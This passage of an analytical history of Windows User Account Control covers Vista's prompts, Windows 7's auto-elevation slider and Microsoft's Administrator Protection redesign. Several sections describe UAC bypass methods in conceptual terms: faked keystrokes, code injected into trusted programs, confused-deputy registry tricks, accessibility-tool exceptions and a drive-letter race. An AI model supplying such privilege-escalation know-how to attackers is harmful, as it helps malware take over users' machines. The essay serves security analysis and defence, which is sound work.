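Much of the irritation came from duplicate prompts. Internet Explorer already warned users before running a downloaded program, so someone who opened the photo editor's installer from the web had to answer that warning and then a UAC prompt right after it. Both dialogs had a purpose, but the user was making a single decision. A programmer who replied to Howard's post had entered a password more than five times in a row while a set of build scripts ran, and had turned UAC off within an hour of installing Vista. The secure desktop made repeated prompts more disruptive because, as BetaNews' *Vista Account Protection Being 'Refined'* (2006) reported, users could do nothing else until they answered.

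People also resented having to confirm things they had just asked for. One member of Microsoft's feedback panel disliked being asked about "what I just told the computer to do". According to Allen, Windows prompts administrators even when they open an installer themselves primarily because it can't verify that the double-click came from the user. The desktop runs without administrator rights, so other ordinary programs can send it keystrokes. The reason is sound, but a user who had just clicked had no way of knowing that malware could have faked the click.

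This defence is weaker for prompts that appeared before the user had decided to change anything. Choosing Manage from the computer's menu brought up a prompt, even if the user only wanted to look. Howard replied that the tool could add users and install drivers. A reader suggested waiting to prompt until the user clicked Apply or OK. Allen similarly advised developers to let everyone open the program, mark the buttons that need administrator rights with a shield, and prompt only when someone clicks one, but Microsoft's management tool didn't do this.

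Users also complained about wording that left them unsure what they were approving. Thurrott's icons triggered a prompt to allow a "File Operation". In Beta 2, deleting one program's shortcut caused a prompt while deleting another's did not. Computerwoche's *Vista trouble spots improve in interim build* explains that Windows showed the prompt only if the program had been installed for every account on the computer. The distinction made sense because deleting a shared icon affects other people, but users couldn't see which icons were shared. Microsoft expected to remove this prompt for administrators before release, but an OSNews reader was still complaining about it in October 2008.

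Jeff Atwood of Coding Horror asked why Vista let people log on as administrators and then treated them as ordinary users, an objection that clearer dialogs would not have answered. He wanted Windows to create standard accounts by default and ask for an administrator's password when necessary. Vista already did this for every account after the first. Microsoft chose the filtered token for the first account because it expected people to stay logged on as administrators rather than switch accounts.

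### "To annoy users"

David Cross, a Microsoft manager who had been in charge of designing UAC, spoke at the RSA security conference in San Francisco on 10 April 2008. CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008) quoted him as saying, "The reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users. I'm serious." A news report from the same week, which Smith copied to a mailing list (*Microsoft*, 2008), contains almost the same words, so the quotation is well attested.

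Cross said Microsoft wanted people to stop running as administrators and wanted software companies to stop requiring it. Changing the habits of the whole software industry took what Cross called "a heavy hammer". A prompt at every launch would make a badly designed program unpleasant to use and give its maker a reason to fix it.

Johansson, by contrast, denied that Microsoft had deliberately made UAC annoying. The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. Microsoft spent months before release removing prompts from Windows, which it wouldn't have done if annoyance had been the goal in itself. Cross's explanation fits the narrower claim that Microsoft knew the remaining prompts would irritate people and counted on that irritation to pressure developers. Users had to put up with the irritation, although they could do little about the software except complain or buy something else.

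Microsoft also let developers use the Windows Vista logo on programs that met its requirements, including proper use of UAC, and promoted the logo as a competitive advantage.

### Microsoft's figures from October 2008

Fathi's post appeared six months after Cross's talk and contained the most detailed data that Microsoft had published on UAC up to then:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
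|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% in Vista's first several months | 33% with Service Pack 1 |
| Software causing prompts | 775,312 programs in the first several months | 168,149 programs and tasks in August 2008 |
| Windows components among the 50 most frequent sources of prompts | 17 in the original Vista | 29 with Service Pack 1 |
| Prompts approved by home administrators | 89% in the original Vista | 91% with Service Pack 1 |

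Service Pack 1 was Vista's first major update. A session ran from logon to logoff, or for 24 hours if the user stayed logged on longer.

The usage data came from people who had volunteered to send Microsoft anonymous reports, and they may have differed from other users. Fathi didn't say how many there were or whether the figures included people who had turned UAC off. According to Cross, 88 percent of Vista users kept it on. If Fathi's 33 percent included people who had turned UAC off, and they logged on as often as everyone else, the share among those who kept it on would have been about 38 percent.

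The number of programs asking for elevation probably fell, but the two counts can't show by how much. Compared directly, they give a fall of 78 percent, and OSNews treated them as proof that UAC was working. However, the earlier count covers "several months", while the later one comes from August 2008 data, and Fathi didn't say that the periods were equally long. A longer period picks up more of the programs that people rarely use. For example, an installer that one volunteer ran once in March would add to a count for the whole spring but not to a count for August. The later figure also includes "tasks", which the earlier description doesn't mention.

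The share of sessions with prompts is easier to compare, and it fell by about a third. Developers were only partly responsible for the drop. Fathi noted that people install less software and change fewer settings as their computers get older, and Service Pack 1 removed some of Windows' own prompts, including some that appeared when users copied files. The figure also doesn't measure how many prompts each session contained.

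The 50 most frequent sources of prompts give better evidence that outside developers had changed their programs. The number from outside Windows fell from 33 in the original Vista to 21 with Service Pack 1, even though Microsoft was also cutting its own prompts. Fathi attributed the drop to software companies' work. Ageing computers could still explain part of it, because people install fewer programs as a computer gets older and so see fewer prompts from installers.

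If Fathi was right, Windows itself caused about 40 percent of all prompts, and the pressure that Cross described had worked better on other companies than on Microsoft. Cross had said that ten programs, some of them Microsoft's, caused 80 percent of prompts, according to Digital Trends' *Windows Vista UAC Meant To Annoy Users*. If so, Microsoft and a few other companies could have removed most of the interruptions without waiting for changes to the hundreds of thousands of remaining programs.

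Microsoft's managers drew different conclusions from how users responded to the prompts. Cross said users cancelled 7 percent of them and took this as a sign that they weren't clicking yes automatically. Fathi worried that approval rates of 89 and 91 percent reflected habit, although the rates could also be that high if almost every request were legitimate.

A laboratory study gave more direct evidence that people didn't understand the dialogs. Only 13 percent of participants could give specific details about why a dialog had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing one. Microsoft then tested new designs that emphasised verified publishers, showed where a file had come from and asked a clearer question. With the new designs, 83 percent could explain the prompt.

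The difference is large, but Fathi didn't give the number of participants or say whether both groups had done the same tasks. The test measured whether people could explain a prompt, which is easier than recognising a harmful program and refusing it. Even so, the result suggests that much of the confusion came from Vista's dialogs rather than a general inability to understand elevation. Fathi promised fewer and clearer prompts in Windows 7.

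## Windows 7: fewer prompts and the dispute over automatic elevation

Windows 7, released in October 2009, reduced the number of prompts in two ways. Microsoft redesigned some tasks so that they no longer needed administrator rights, and Windows sometimes granted those rights without asking. The redesign caused little controversy, but people argued about the automatic grants for much of the test period.

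### The slider

In Vista, UAC was either on or off. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, a blog post from January 2009, introduced a slider with four positions:

| Position | When an administrator sees a prompt | Where the prompt appears |
|---|---|---|
| Always notify | Whenever anything needs elevation, as in Vista | Secure desktop |
| Notify me only when programs try to make changes to my computer (default) | When another company's program needs elevation, but not for most Windows components | Secure desktop |
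| The same, without dimming the desktop | As for the default | Normal desktop |
| Never notify | Never | – |

If the administrator from the earlier examples installs the photo editor on Windows 7 at the default setting, the installer causes the same prompt as it did on Vista. But if the administrator then uses Explorer, Windows' file manager, to create a folder in Program Files, no prompt appears. According to Ars Technica's *Windows 7's UAC is a broken mess; mend it or end it* (2009), the original version of Vista prompted twice for this, once to create the folder and once to name it. Vista's Service Pack 1 reduced this to one prompt.

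Microsoft offered the position without the secure desktop because some video drivers were slow to switch screens. Leo Davidson, a Windows developer who sharply criticized the new design, complained in *Windows 7 UAC whitelist* of black screens lasting up to ten seconds. People who chose this position avoided the delay but lost the secure desktop's protection against programs that tamper with the dialog.

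Besides turning off the prompts, "Never notify" disabled Internet Explorer's Protected Mode and the redirection of files and settings. It also gave full administrator rights to every program that an administrator started.

The new default made no difference to standard users, who still had to enter an administrator's password whenever a task needed elevation, even if the program was part of Windows.

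### Prompts that Microsoft removed by redesign

Windows 7 merged prompts that were part of the same decision, such as those previously shown when someone launched an installer from Internet Explorer. It also let standard users do more. Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control* lists installing drivers from Windows Update, pairing Bluetooth devices and resetting a network adapter. Russinovich adds viewing the firewall settings, which changes nothing.

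Microsoft compared the number of prompts for several tasks with Vista Service Pack 1:

| Task | Windows 7 default | Always notify |
|---|---|---|
| Change personalisation settings | None | Fewer |
| Set up and troubleshoot a network | None | Fewer |
| Install ActiveX controls (browser add-ons) | Fewer | Fewer |
| Move files and settings from an old computer | Fewer | Same number |
| Set up backups | None | Same number |

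The "Always notify" column shows the effect of the redesign alone, because Windows doesn't elevate anything silently at that setting. Microsoft had reduced the number of elevations needed for network setup, for example. Setting up backups still needed as many as before, and the default setting only made them silent.

The same comparison lists no prompts for installing or removing software at the default setting. That can't be true of installers from companies other than Microsoft, because Microsoft says elsewhere on the page that the default setting still notifies users when a program tries to change the computer.

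### Which programs Windows elevates without asking

Windows uses auto-elevation to give administrator rights to chosen Windows components without a prompt. Russinovich set out the test for an ordinary program:

1. It must carry the digital signature that Microsoft uses for code included with Windows. Microsoft's other signatures don't count, so software that Microsoft distributes separately doesn't qualify.

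2. It must be in one of a few protected folders, such as System32, that standard users can't change. Otherwise, malware without administrator rights could put a harmful file next to a trusted program and wait for the program to load it.

3. Its manifest must mark it for auto-elevation, or its name must be on a list built into Windows. Microsoft needed the list for a few programs that it also supplied for older versions of Windows, where the mark would have caused an error.

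Task Manager passes the checks for automatic elevation, so an administrator can use it to control other users' processes without seeing a prompt. The photo editor's installer fails the first check.

Windows applies an extra check to the Microsoft Management Console, a program that opens many administrative tools. The file that specifies which tools the console opens must also have the Windows signature, be in a protected folder and appear on an internal list. Without this check, anyone could use the trusted console to open an untrusted tool.

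Explorer, by contrast, runs without administrator rights. When the user creates a folder in Program Files, Explorer passes the job to a small component that can only copy, move, rename, link and delete files. Windows elevates that component silently if it is part of Windows and a Windows program requested it. The requesting program doesn't need a mark in its manifest. This limits what runs with administrator rights, but Windows has to trust whatever Explorer requests.

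Microsoft did not mark Cmd.exe, the traditional Windows command shell, for auto-elevation. A shell runs whatever commands it is given, so if Cmd.exe had auto-elevated, any program could have used it to run a script with administrator rights. Russinovich added that most people never need an elevated command prompt. PowerShell and Windows Scripting Host, which also run users' code, did not auto-elevate either, according to Ars Technica's *Windows 7 UAC flaws and how to fix them*.

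Microsoft chose which programs to elevate automatically by asking whether a developer could come to depend on administrator rights by accident or with trivial effort, rather than whether malware could get them on purpose. This fits UAC's main aim of making developers fix their software.

People had been asking since Vista's test versions for a way to add their own programs to the list, usually because a program they used every day prompted them every time. Russinovich sympathised but thought developers would then stop fixing their programs. Letting only administrators change the list wouldn't have helped, because an installer already runs with administrator rights once the user approves it. The photo editor's installer could have added the photo editor to the list, and the user would never have seen another prompt from it.

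This is a good argument against letting programs add themselves to the list, but a weaker one against a list that only a person could change, through a dialog on the secure desktop. An installer with administrator rights might still have found a way around that restriction.

### The experiment behind the default

In the February 2009 post *Update on UAC*, Jon DeVaan, one of the executives responsible for developing Windows, described an experiment Microsoft had run on a pre-release version of Windows 7. Microsoft set half the participants' computers to the new default and half to "Always notify", then monitored the prompts, the participants' attitudes and the malware on their machines.

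People who saw more than two prompts in a session found them irritating and felt that they interfered with using the computer. A session lasted from switching the computer on to switching it off, or one day, whichever was shorter. About 15 percent of sessions with "Always notify" had more than two prompts, compared with about 4 percent with the new default. Both groups used Windows 7, so the difference comes from the setting and not from the tasks that Microsoft had redesigned.

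The new default therefore moved roughly one in nine sessions below the irritation threshold. Even with "Always notify", about 85 percent of sessions had no more than two prompts, so most of the irritation came from a minority of sessions.

DeVaan also wrote that, according to Microsoft's research, the information in the dialog helped people much less as the number of prompts rose. That would be a stronger reason to reduce prompts than irritation, but DeVaan gave no figures, and the experiment's published results don't show whether people who saw fewer prompts read them more carefully.

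Microsoft found no meaningful difference in malware between the groups. It counted a machine as infected if Windows Defender, its anti-malware program, had removed something from it. DeVaan did not publish how many people took part, how Microsoft recruited them, how long the experiment lasted or how many machines in each group had malware.

Without those numbers, the malware result is hard to interpret. Suppose each group had 1,000 people and 1 percent of those with "Always notify" got malware. If the new default doubled the risk, we would expect about 20 infected machines with the new default and 10 with "Always notify", a difference that chance could plausibly produce. With fewer participants, Microsoft could have missed an even larger effect.

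The count could also have missed infections that a prompt might have prevented, because malware with administrator rights can hide from Defender or switch it off. Hardly any malware could have been written for the new default, which existed only in test versions. The result is reasonable evidence that removing the prompts made little difference against the malware of the time, but it couldn't show what would happen once attackers adapted.

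DeVaan said Microsoft would use the public beta to see whether the results held in a much broader study. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published that comparison.

Paul Cook, Microsoft's director of enterprise security for Windows 7, told Computerworld that the company expected 29 percent fewer UAC prompts than in Vista, based on beta and internal testing. He said Microsoft had reduced prompting at 16 points in Windows, and he personally expected a larger drop once less technical people used Windows 7.

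The 29 percent forecast is plausible, since by Fathi's account Windows itself had caused about 40 percent of Vista's prompts. Windows 7 removed many of these but not all, and testers probably install more software than other people. There seems to be no published count from after the release to check the forecast against.

### Switching UAC off without a prompt

Beta testers noticed that the slider was a Windows setting. At the default position, Windows showed no prompt when an administrator changed Windows settings, even if the change turned UAC off. Testers reported this through Microsoft's feedback site. One wrote that it had become the site's highest-rated Windows 7 bug before Microsoft closed the report, calling the behaviour "by design".

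On 30 January 2009, Long Zheng took up the complaint on the blog I Started Something (2009). With the developer Rafael Rivera, Zheng published a short script that sent keystrokes to the control panel to move the slider to the bottom, without triggering a prompt. After a restart, any program set to open at logon would have run with full administrator rights. The script worked only in administrator accounts, which most home users had.

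The attack worked because Windows couldn't distinguish a person's keystrokes from those sent by a program. Frantzen (2009), in *Windows 7*, identified this as the difficult part of the new default, which was supposed to notify people about changes made by programs but not about changes they made themselves. Vista had avoided the problem by prompting in both cases. Zheng asked Microsoft only to require a prompt on the secure desktop for any change to the UAC setting, not to return to Vista's approach.

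Rivera then found a second flaw, which The Register's *Windows 7 UAC flaw silently elevates malware access* (2009) reported on 4 February. The beta auto-elevated Rundll32, the Windows tool whose name had confused people in Vista's prompts. Rundll32 runs code from other files, so malware could use it to run harmful code with elevated privileges. Microsoft had excluded command shells from auto-elevation for much the same reason. The final version of Windows 7 no longer auto-elevated Rundll32.

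DeVaan defended Microsoft in his post, arguing that neither flaw was a vulnerability, because malware had to be running on the computer already to exploit either one, and Windows had other defences against that. Microsoft's mail program, for example, blocked dangerous attachments. DeVaan added that UAC was not a security boundary, that clever malware would avoid anything that needed elevation, and that anyone worried could choose "Always notify".

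Most of this was true, but it didn't answer Zheng's request. Commenters replied that they didn't object to the default and wanted only one extra prompt, when something changed the UAC setting. One compared it to letting a child's visiting friend take a drink from the fridge without asking, but not remove the lock from the bedroom door.

Another commenter doubted that the extra prompt would achieve much, because most installers ask for administrator rights anyway, and once the user approved a malicious one, it could change the setting directly. This is a fair point about malicious installers, but Zheng's script needed no approval.

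Microsoft changed its position within hours. Computerwoche's *Microsoft caves in, will change Windows 7 UAC* dates both posts to the same Thursday, and I Started Something puts the gap at three hours. In Microsoft's *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up*, DeVaan and Steven Sinofsky announced two changes for the next test version. The slider would run at the high integrity level, so ordinary programs could no longer send it keystrokes, and Windows would ask for confirmation before changing the setting. They said Microsoft had already planned the first change and had added the second because of the feedback.

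They compared the setting to a password, which people can change only after entering the current one. Both changes reached users. Microsoft's *User Account Control in Windows 7 Best Practices*, written for the finished product, states that administrators get a consent prompt when they view or change the slider.

Ars Technica called the reversal inconsistent because, if UAC wasn't a security boundary, Microsoft had no reason to restore prompts whose only purpose was security. DeVaan and Sinofsky accepted that they were making an exception, but it was a sensible one. Changing the UAC setting could silence every later warning, and most people would change it once at most, so the extra prompt added a lot of protection while interrupting almost nobody.

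### How other programs could borrow Windows' trust

Davidson's objection was harder to fix because it concerned auto-elevation itself. On 5 February 2009, Davidson wrote a program that copied a file into Program Files without administrator rights or a prompt. Four days later, an extended version could run any program with administrator rights, again without a prompt.

Windows had always let programs running in the same account and at the same integrity level interfere with each other. Debugging tools depend on this, and it did little harm as long as all those programs had the same rights. Auto-elevation gave some of them an extra privilege. Explorer, for example, could now have protected files changed without a prompt. The photo editor couldn't do this itself, but it could put its own code into Explorer, and Windows would treat that code's requests as Explorer's.

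Windows checked which program made a request, but not where the code running inside it came from. A program's signature and its location in a protected folder don't show what has happened to it since it started.

Microsoft had also granted the privilege widely. In the test versions, Davidson found that Calculator, Notepad and Paint could use the elevated file component. A user could open Paint, choose "Open" and create a folder in Program Files from the dialog. Calculator had no reason to change protected files, so granting it the privilege mainly gave malware another program to exploit.

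Shortening the list wouldn't have solved the problem while Explorer was on it. Ars Technica thought the flaw was essentially unfixable without bringing back many of the prompts Microsoft had set out to remove. Davidson's program still worked on the released version of Windows 7 at the default UAC setting, but Windows did prompt users who chose "Always notify" or ran a standard user account.

### "No more or less secure"

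Russinovich agreed that programs could gain administrator rights this way. He argued that honest developers wouldn't do it, because it took deliberate effort and fixing their software would be better. Malware could do it, but it could also gain administrator rights on Vista by tampering with elevations that the user approved. He concluded that the new default was "no more or less secure" against malware than "Always notify".

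In an example Russinovich gave, with prompts turned on, malware in the user's account could wait until the user opened an unsigned installer called Setup.exe and replace it with a harmful file of the same name. The dialog would look the same. Malware could also start an elevation itself, and Russinovich had publicly demonstrated how it could hijack the process.

Zheng replied on the blog I Started Something that an attack on Vista still had to involve a prompt at some point, while malware on Windows 7 could start a trusted Windows program and use its rights straight away. Ars Technica likewise wrote that on Vista the user had to approve a program the malware had tampered with, while on Windows 7 the attack worked every time.

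The critics were right about this difference, which matters most when malware gets in through a flaw in another program. I Started Something's *Windows 7 UAC code-injection vulnerability* (2009) gave the example of flaws that let an attacker run code remotely. If an attacker got in through a document viewer running with standard user rights, Vista limited the attacker to those rights until the user approved an elevation. Under the Windows 7 default, the attacker could elevate without a prompt that might have made the user suspicious.

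The delay on Vista may not have been long, though. By Fathi's figures, a third of sessions with Service Pack 1 had at least one prompt. If each session had an independent one-in-three chance of a prompt, at least one would have appeared within five sessions about 87 percent of the time. The malware would also have needed a program it could tamper with, but a home administrator would probably have approved the prompt, since home administrators approved about nine in ten.

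Russinovich was therefore roughly right that determined malware could eventually get administrator rights, but wrong about how soon, how reliably and how visibly it could do so. The old setting's advantage was greatest for people who rarely installed anything and refused unexpected prompts.

Microsoft's description of the slider also contradicted the claim. In the text, as reproduced by WindowsObserver, Microsoft called "Always notify" the most secure setting and warned that, under the default, malicious software could take advantage of certain Windows programs by passing them commands or data. Zheng had asked Microsoft to tell people about the added risk, and this text did so, but only for those who opened the settings or read the help.

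The argument about honest developers is harder to judge. Zheng reported that one developer had already expressed interest in using the technique to spare customers the prompts. A commenter who claimed to write software said they "wouldn't think twice" about it. Two people are very little evidence of what the industry would do, but they do show that some developers were tempted, which Russinovich had thought unlikely. A company that used the technique would have risked antivirus programs treating its product as malware.

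Microsoft's anti-virus program began detecting Davidson's demonstration as a hacking tool. Davidson reported that recompiling the same code avoided detection, and asked why Microsoft would block a program that supposedly demonstrated nothing important.

### One rule for Microsoft's programs

Davidson also considered the default unfair. Task Manager could gain administrator rights without a prompt, but competing tools couldn't, not even Process Explorer, a more capable tool that Microsoft offered separately. Users couldn't remove programs from the list. Davidson used a different file manager, so he gained nothing from Explorer's exemption but was still exposed to any malware that exploited it.

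According to Davidson, most of Vista's excess prompts came from the way Microsoft had written Explorer and the control panels, and UAC itself had always allowed better designs. A 2007 version of Directory Opus, a third-party file manager, had an administrator mode in which the user approved one prompt and could then make any number of protected changes until a time limit expired. This resembled sudo's cache, but the approval covered only one program and the user chose when to start the mode. Davidson acknowledged that other programs could send clicks and keystrokes to the Directory Opus window while the mode was active. Explorer on Windows 7 was exposed in a similar way all the time, without the user's agreement.

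Russinovich explained that prompts didn't encourage Microsoft to improve Windows, but did force users to click through a dialog that most of them didn't read. This makes sense if prompts are meant to put pressure on developers. Microsoft's managers could tell their own programmers to fix a component, but could influence other companies only indirectly.

But Microsoft hadn't finished fixing its own components, and auto-elevation made it easier to put off fixing the rest. The backup tool still needed as many elevations as on Vista. If another company had left its program unchanged, its customers would have kept seeing the prompts. Ars Technica described this as one rule for Microsoft and another for everyone else, and the comparison with Vista supports that.

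Davidson argued that the default made no sense for anyone. People who cared about silent elevation should choose "Always notify", and people who didn't should have Windows approve every request automatically. This argument is a good test of Microsoft's reasoning, because Microsoft was defending prompts for other companies' programs while dismissing a way for any program to avoid them.

As advice to users, it overlooks what the remaining prompts did. Users saw a prompt when an ordinary installer was about to change the whole computer, and the prompts stopped older malware written on the assumption that it would have administrator rights. A prompt that a determined attacker can avoid may still catch careless software and unsophisticated attacks. But a program that hasn't triggered a prompt may have administrator rights anyway.

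The exemption probably did the most harm to Microsoft's long-term aim of moving people to standard user accounts. Standard users could now install drivers and repair a network connection without help, so Davidson exaggerated in writing that nothing had improved for them. But administrators gained far more. Someone who followed Microsoft's advice and switched to a standard account had to type an administrator's password to set up a backup, which administrators could do in Windows 7 without a prompt.

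## How programs got round the prompt, and the attempt to rebuild it

Russinovich published the argument that UAC wasn't a security boundary on 12 February 2007, soon after Vista's release, according to the link in Microsoft's *Very informative UAC blog post from Mark Russinovich*. Microsoft made the same argument to critics of Windows 7 two years later, and kept to it for well over a decade while other people collected ways to bypass the prompt. Microsoft then tried to build a version of UAC that it could defend.

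### Why Microsoft wouldn't call UAC a boundary

Russinovich's post for Microsoft began with PsExec, a tool that could start a program without administrator rights inside an administrator's account on Windows XP. The program still ran under the same user's account, so malware in it could tamper with that user's other programs and use their rights. Russinovich recommended the tool anyway, because few people used this kind of restriction and malware authors hadn't bothered to write a way around it. Vista built a stronger version of the restriction into Windows, which gave malware authors a reason to write one.

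Microsoft could have closed some of the gaps by making Windows less convenient. It could have required everyone to press Ctrl+Alt+Delete before typing a password into a credential prompt, or run an administrator's elevated programs in a separate account, where those programs would have lost easy access to the user's files and settings. It did neither. Russinovich concluded that because elevation wasn't a boundary, ways round it were not security bugs, "regardless of ease or scope". Russinovich still thought the imperfect barrier was worth having, because without it most people would have gone on using administrator rights all day.

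Few users could have guessed any of this from the dialog. Russinovich admitted in 2009 that the consent prompt "looks and smells like a security feature", and that the secure desktop and integrity levels reinforced that impression.

Microsoft's servicing criteria, first published in September 2018, give UAC's goal as preventing unwanted system-wide changes without an administrator's consent. A silent bypass defeats that goal. Microsoft does not promise a fix, on the grounds that bypassing a defence-in-depth feature poses no direct risk by itself, since the attacker must also have found another vulnerability or tricked someone into running a program. This is true, but people do get tricked into running programs, and the bypass then lets an attacker who controls one account take control of the machine.

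### Eighty-one published techniques

In January 2026, James Forshaw, the Google Project Zero researcher whom Microsoft asked to test UAC's replacement, reported that the public catalogue UACMe listed 81 techniques for bypassing UAC to gain administrator rights.

Some of the 81 techniques no longer work because Microsoft has closed them in major Windows updates, and many exploit the same few weaknesses through different Windows programs. But the catalogue can only include techniques that somebody has made public.

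According to Forshaw, Microsoft never officially acknowledges fixing a UAC bypass. Administrators therefore can't look up which of the 81 bypasses still work on their computers. In 2017 Forshaw reported a way to fool the check that decides whether a program is in a protected folder. In a second article for Google Project Zero, Forshaw wrote that Microsoft issued no security bulletin but fixed the flaw in a later version of Windows.

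### One account, two sets of rights

Many bypass techniques relied on an administrator's elevated and ordinary programs sharing an account. Russinovich explained that Microsoft kept this arrangement because people expect their settings and add-ons to work in elevated programs too.

Russinovich pointed out, for example, that the dialogs in which people choose a file or folder load add-ons listed in the user's own settings, which any program the user runs can change. If the photo editor's installer opens such a dialog to ask where to put its files, it may load an add-on that malware registered earlier. The add-on then runs with administrator rights, even though the user approved a genuine installer and the prompt identified it correctly.

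Integrity levels don't prevent this, because the elevated process itself reads what the ordinary program left for it.

Sharing an account also weakened Windows' protection of access tokens. According to Google Project Zero, an ordinary program could sometimes borrow an elevated process's token. Windows originally checked that the program and the token belonged to the same user and had compatible integrity levels, but not whether the token was elevated.

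### Genuine programs acting on false information

Davidson's program exploited auto-elevation by putting its own code into a trusted Windows program. Other techniques instead changed the information that a trusted program relied on.

*Evolving the Windows User Model*, by an engineer posting as spoofy (2025) who works on a Microsoft team that reviews Windows features for security, gives the example of a Windows administration tool that elevated without a prompt. To find out which program to open next, the tool searched the user's own settings before the system's. Normally the user's settings had no such entry, so the tool found the right program. But any ordinary program could add an entry to the user's settings naming a different program, and Windows would run that program with administrator rights.

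Scheduled maintenance had a similar weakness. Windows runs some jobs, such as disk cleanup, with administrator rights and no prompt, since nobody may be at the keyboard. An ordinary program could start some of these jobs at any time and influence them through the user's settings.

Security specialists call a program misused in this way a confused deputy. It uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Checking its digital signature doesn't help, because the program is genuine and unaltered.

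### The exception for accessibility tools

A screen reader has to read the text in an elevated program's window, and a person who can't use a mouse may need software to click its buttons. UAC blocks ordinary programs from doing either, so Microsoft created an exception called UI Access.

Windows can't show a consent prompt before starting one of these tools, because the user may need the tool to answer the prompt. According to Google Project Zero, it instead checks that the program:

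- declares in its manifest that it needs UI Access
- carries a digital signature that the computer trusts, which doesn't have to come from Microsoft
- is in a folder that only administrators can change

If an administrator starts such an accessibility tool, Windows runs it at the high integrity level, even though the tool doesn't have administrator rights. This stops ordinary programs from tampering with it. But a process at that level can take control of an elevated program that has a window, so malware that gets into the tool can gain administrator rights.

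Malware had a good chance of getting into the tools, because they ran in the user's ordinary account and relied on its settings. Forshaw considered this a long-standing, underestimated problem. Removing the exception would have left some disabled people unable to use any elevated program, so Microsoft had to make it safer instead.

### A separate account, or more prompts

If a standard user needs to install the photo editor and a technician types an administrator's password, Windows runs the installer in the technician's account. Malware in the standard user's account can't change the technician's settings or use the technician's tokens.

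Russinovich didn't consider even this a full boundary. The two accounts' programs still run in the same logon session and share an area of memory for exchanging data, so malware could plant something there for the elevated program to read. He considered such attacks relatively sophisticated. People who wanted the guarantees of a boundary had to switch to a separate administrator session with Fast User Switching.

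A separate account also needs a password, which the technician has to type into a session that may already contain malware. Forshaw therefore thought this kind of elevation was useful mainly for technical support.

"Always notify" doesn't require another account or password, but it protects less. It turns off auto-elevation, so a technique that used a trusted Windows program to gain rights silently now produces a prompt. But the prompt may name only the Windows program, so the user could reasonably approve it. Elevated programs still share the user's settings, so malware can prepare a false add-on and wait for the user to install something. "Always notify" also doesn't add a prompt when scheduled jobs run or accessibility tools start.

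It is still the better setting for someone who stays logged on as an administrator, because it makes many of the known techniques visible. According to Forshaw, few people change the default.

### Administrator Protection

Administrator Protection, Microsoft's redesign of UAC for Windows 11, gives each administrator a second, hidden account. Suppose someone who has turned it on double-clicks the photo editor's installer:

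1. Windows asks the user to authorise the installer. By default, Microsoft requires credentials, but the administrators of a company's computers can choose a simple consent prompt instead. The user normally answers through Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system, with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan.

2. Windows finds the hidden account linked to the user, or creates it if this is the first elevation. According to spoofy, the account belongs to the administrators' group but has no password, so there is nothing for malware to steal or for the user to remember. Only certain system processes can log on to it.

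3. Windows logs the hidden account on and creates a new access token for the installer.

4. The installer runs in the hidden account, with that account's own files and settings. When it closes, Windows destroys the token, according to Microsoft.

The user has to authorise the next elevated program separately. Nothing here corresponds to sudo's timestamp record or to the full token that ordinary UAC creates when an administrator logs on.

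| | UAC for an administrator | UAC for a standard user | Administrator Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account that runs the elevated program | The user's own | Another administrator's | A hidden account linked to the user |
| Shares the user's settings | Yes | No | No |
| What the user must supply | A click, by default | An administrator's credentials | The user's own credentials, by default |
| Auto-elevation of Windows programs | Yes, by default | No | No |

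In a January 2025 post, spoofy estimated that ending auto-elevation would remove 23 programs and about 92 smaller components from the parts of Windows that attackers could exploit. Windows kept an exception for programs listed in certain start-up settings, which only an administrator can change. Spoofy expected users to see more prompts than before but far fewer than on Vista, because Microsoft had since removed many of the causes, but gave no figures for either comparison.

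Microsoft tested 79 known UAC bypasses and reported that Administrator Protection "fully or partially" mitigated all but one. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how many it mitigated only partially. For example, a bypass that now triggers a prompt may count as mitigated, even though the user can still approve the prompt.

Separate settings also cause problems for legitimate software. If the photo editor's installer saves the user's preferences while running in the hidden account, the editor may not find them when the user opens it normally. Microsoft warns that some programs rely on their elevated and ordinary parts sharing a profile and may need changes. Vista's designers had kept everything in one account because of such programs.

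### Nine ways past the new design

Microsoft sent Forshaw a design document and promised to fix any flaws before release or in a security bulletin. The document left some details open, so Forshaw had to define a successful attack himself. The Google Project Zero review counted an attack as successful if an ordinary program changed the hidden account's files or settings, took over one of its processes, or started a process with administrator rights without a prompt. Getting the user to approve a misleading prompt didn't count.

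Forshaw found nine ways to get round the prompt, one of which depended on the new tokens. Windows keeps a separate table of drive letters for each logon session, which it creates when a program in that session first opens a file. Anyone who controls the table can point drive C: somewhere else, so that a program loads false system files. Forshaw had known for years that an ordinary program could make Windows create this table for an administrator's session and end up controlling it.

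The trick seemed useless on ordinary UAC, because all of an administrator's elevated programs share a session, and one of them would almost certainly have opened a file before malware could run. Administrator Protection starts a new session for every elevated program, and each session begins without a table. An ordinary program that acted quickly enough could take control of the table before the elevated program opened its first file.

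The attack depended on a combination of five separate Windows behaviours, including a protection that Microsoft had added against other attacks on drive letters. Forshaw didn't necessarily blame Microsoft for missing the flaw in testing, since finding it had required already knowing about the odd way Windows created the table. Microsoft changed Windows so that an ordinary program can no longer create the table this way.

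Five of the nine bypasses came from the exception for accessibility tools. The version Forshaw tested ran the user's elevated programs in the hidden account but still ran accessibility tools in the ordinary account at the high integrity level. For example, the on-screen keyboard loaded code from a location that malware could change through the user's settings. Malware in such a tool could then take over a process belonging to the hidden account, as Forshaw explained in the second Google Project Zero article. Windows now runs accessibility tools with a restricted version of the hidden account's token, so they no longer use settings that ordinary programs can change.

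Some of the bypasses were already public, including one that Forshaw had described on a blog. Forshaw had worried that Microsoft would overlook it, and thought it had "slipped through the cracks" because it was only a UAC bypass. The 2007 policy had never required Microsoft to fix these known weaknesses, so the code on which it built the new protection still had them.

Microsoft's assessment was also too optimistic about at least one technique, or it described a different test version. Spoofy listed attacks on the disk cleanup job among those that separate settings had mitigated, but Forshaw found that one such attack still worked and reported it. Forshaw thought more rigorous testing during development would have caught many of the older bypasses.

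Microsoft has now fixed all nine, which is good evidence that it took the project seriously. But one researcher's review can't show how many flaws remain. Forshaw said this himself and encouraged others to look for more.

### Released, withdrawn and released again

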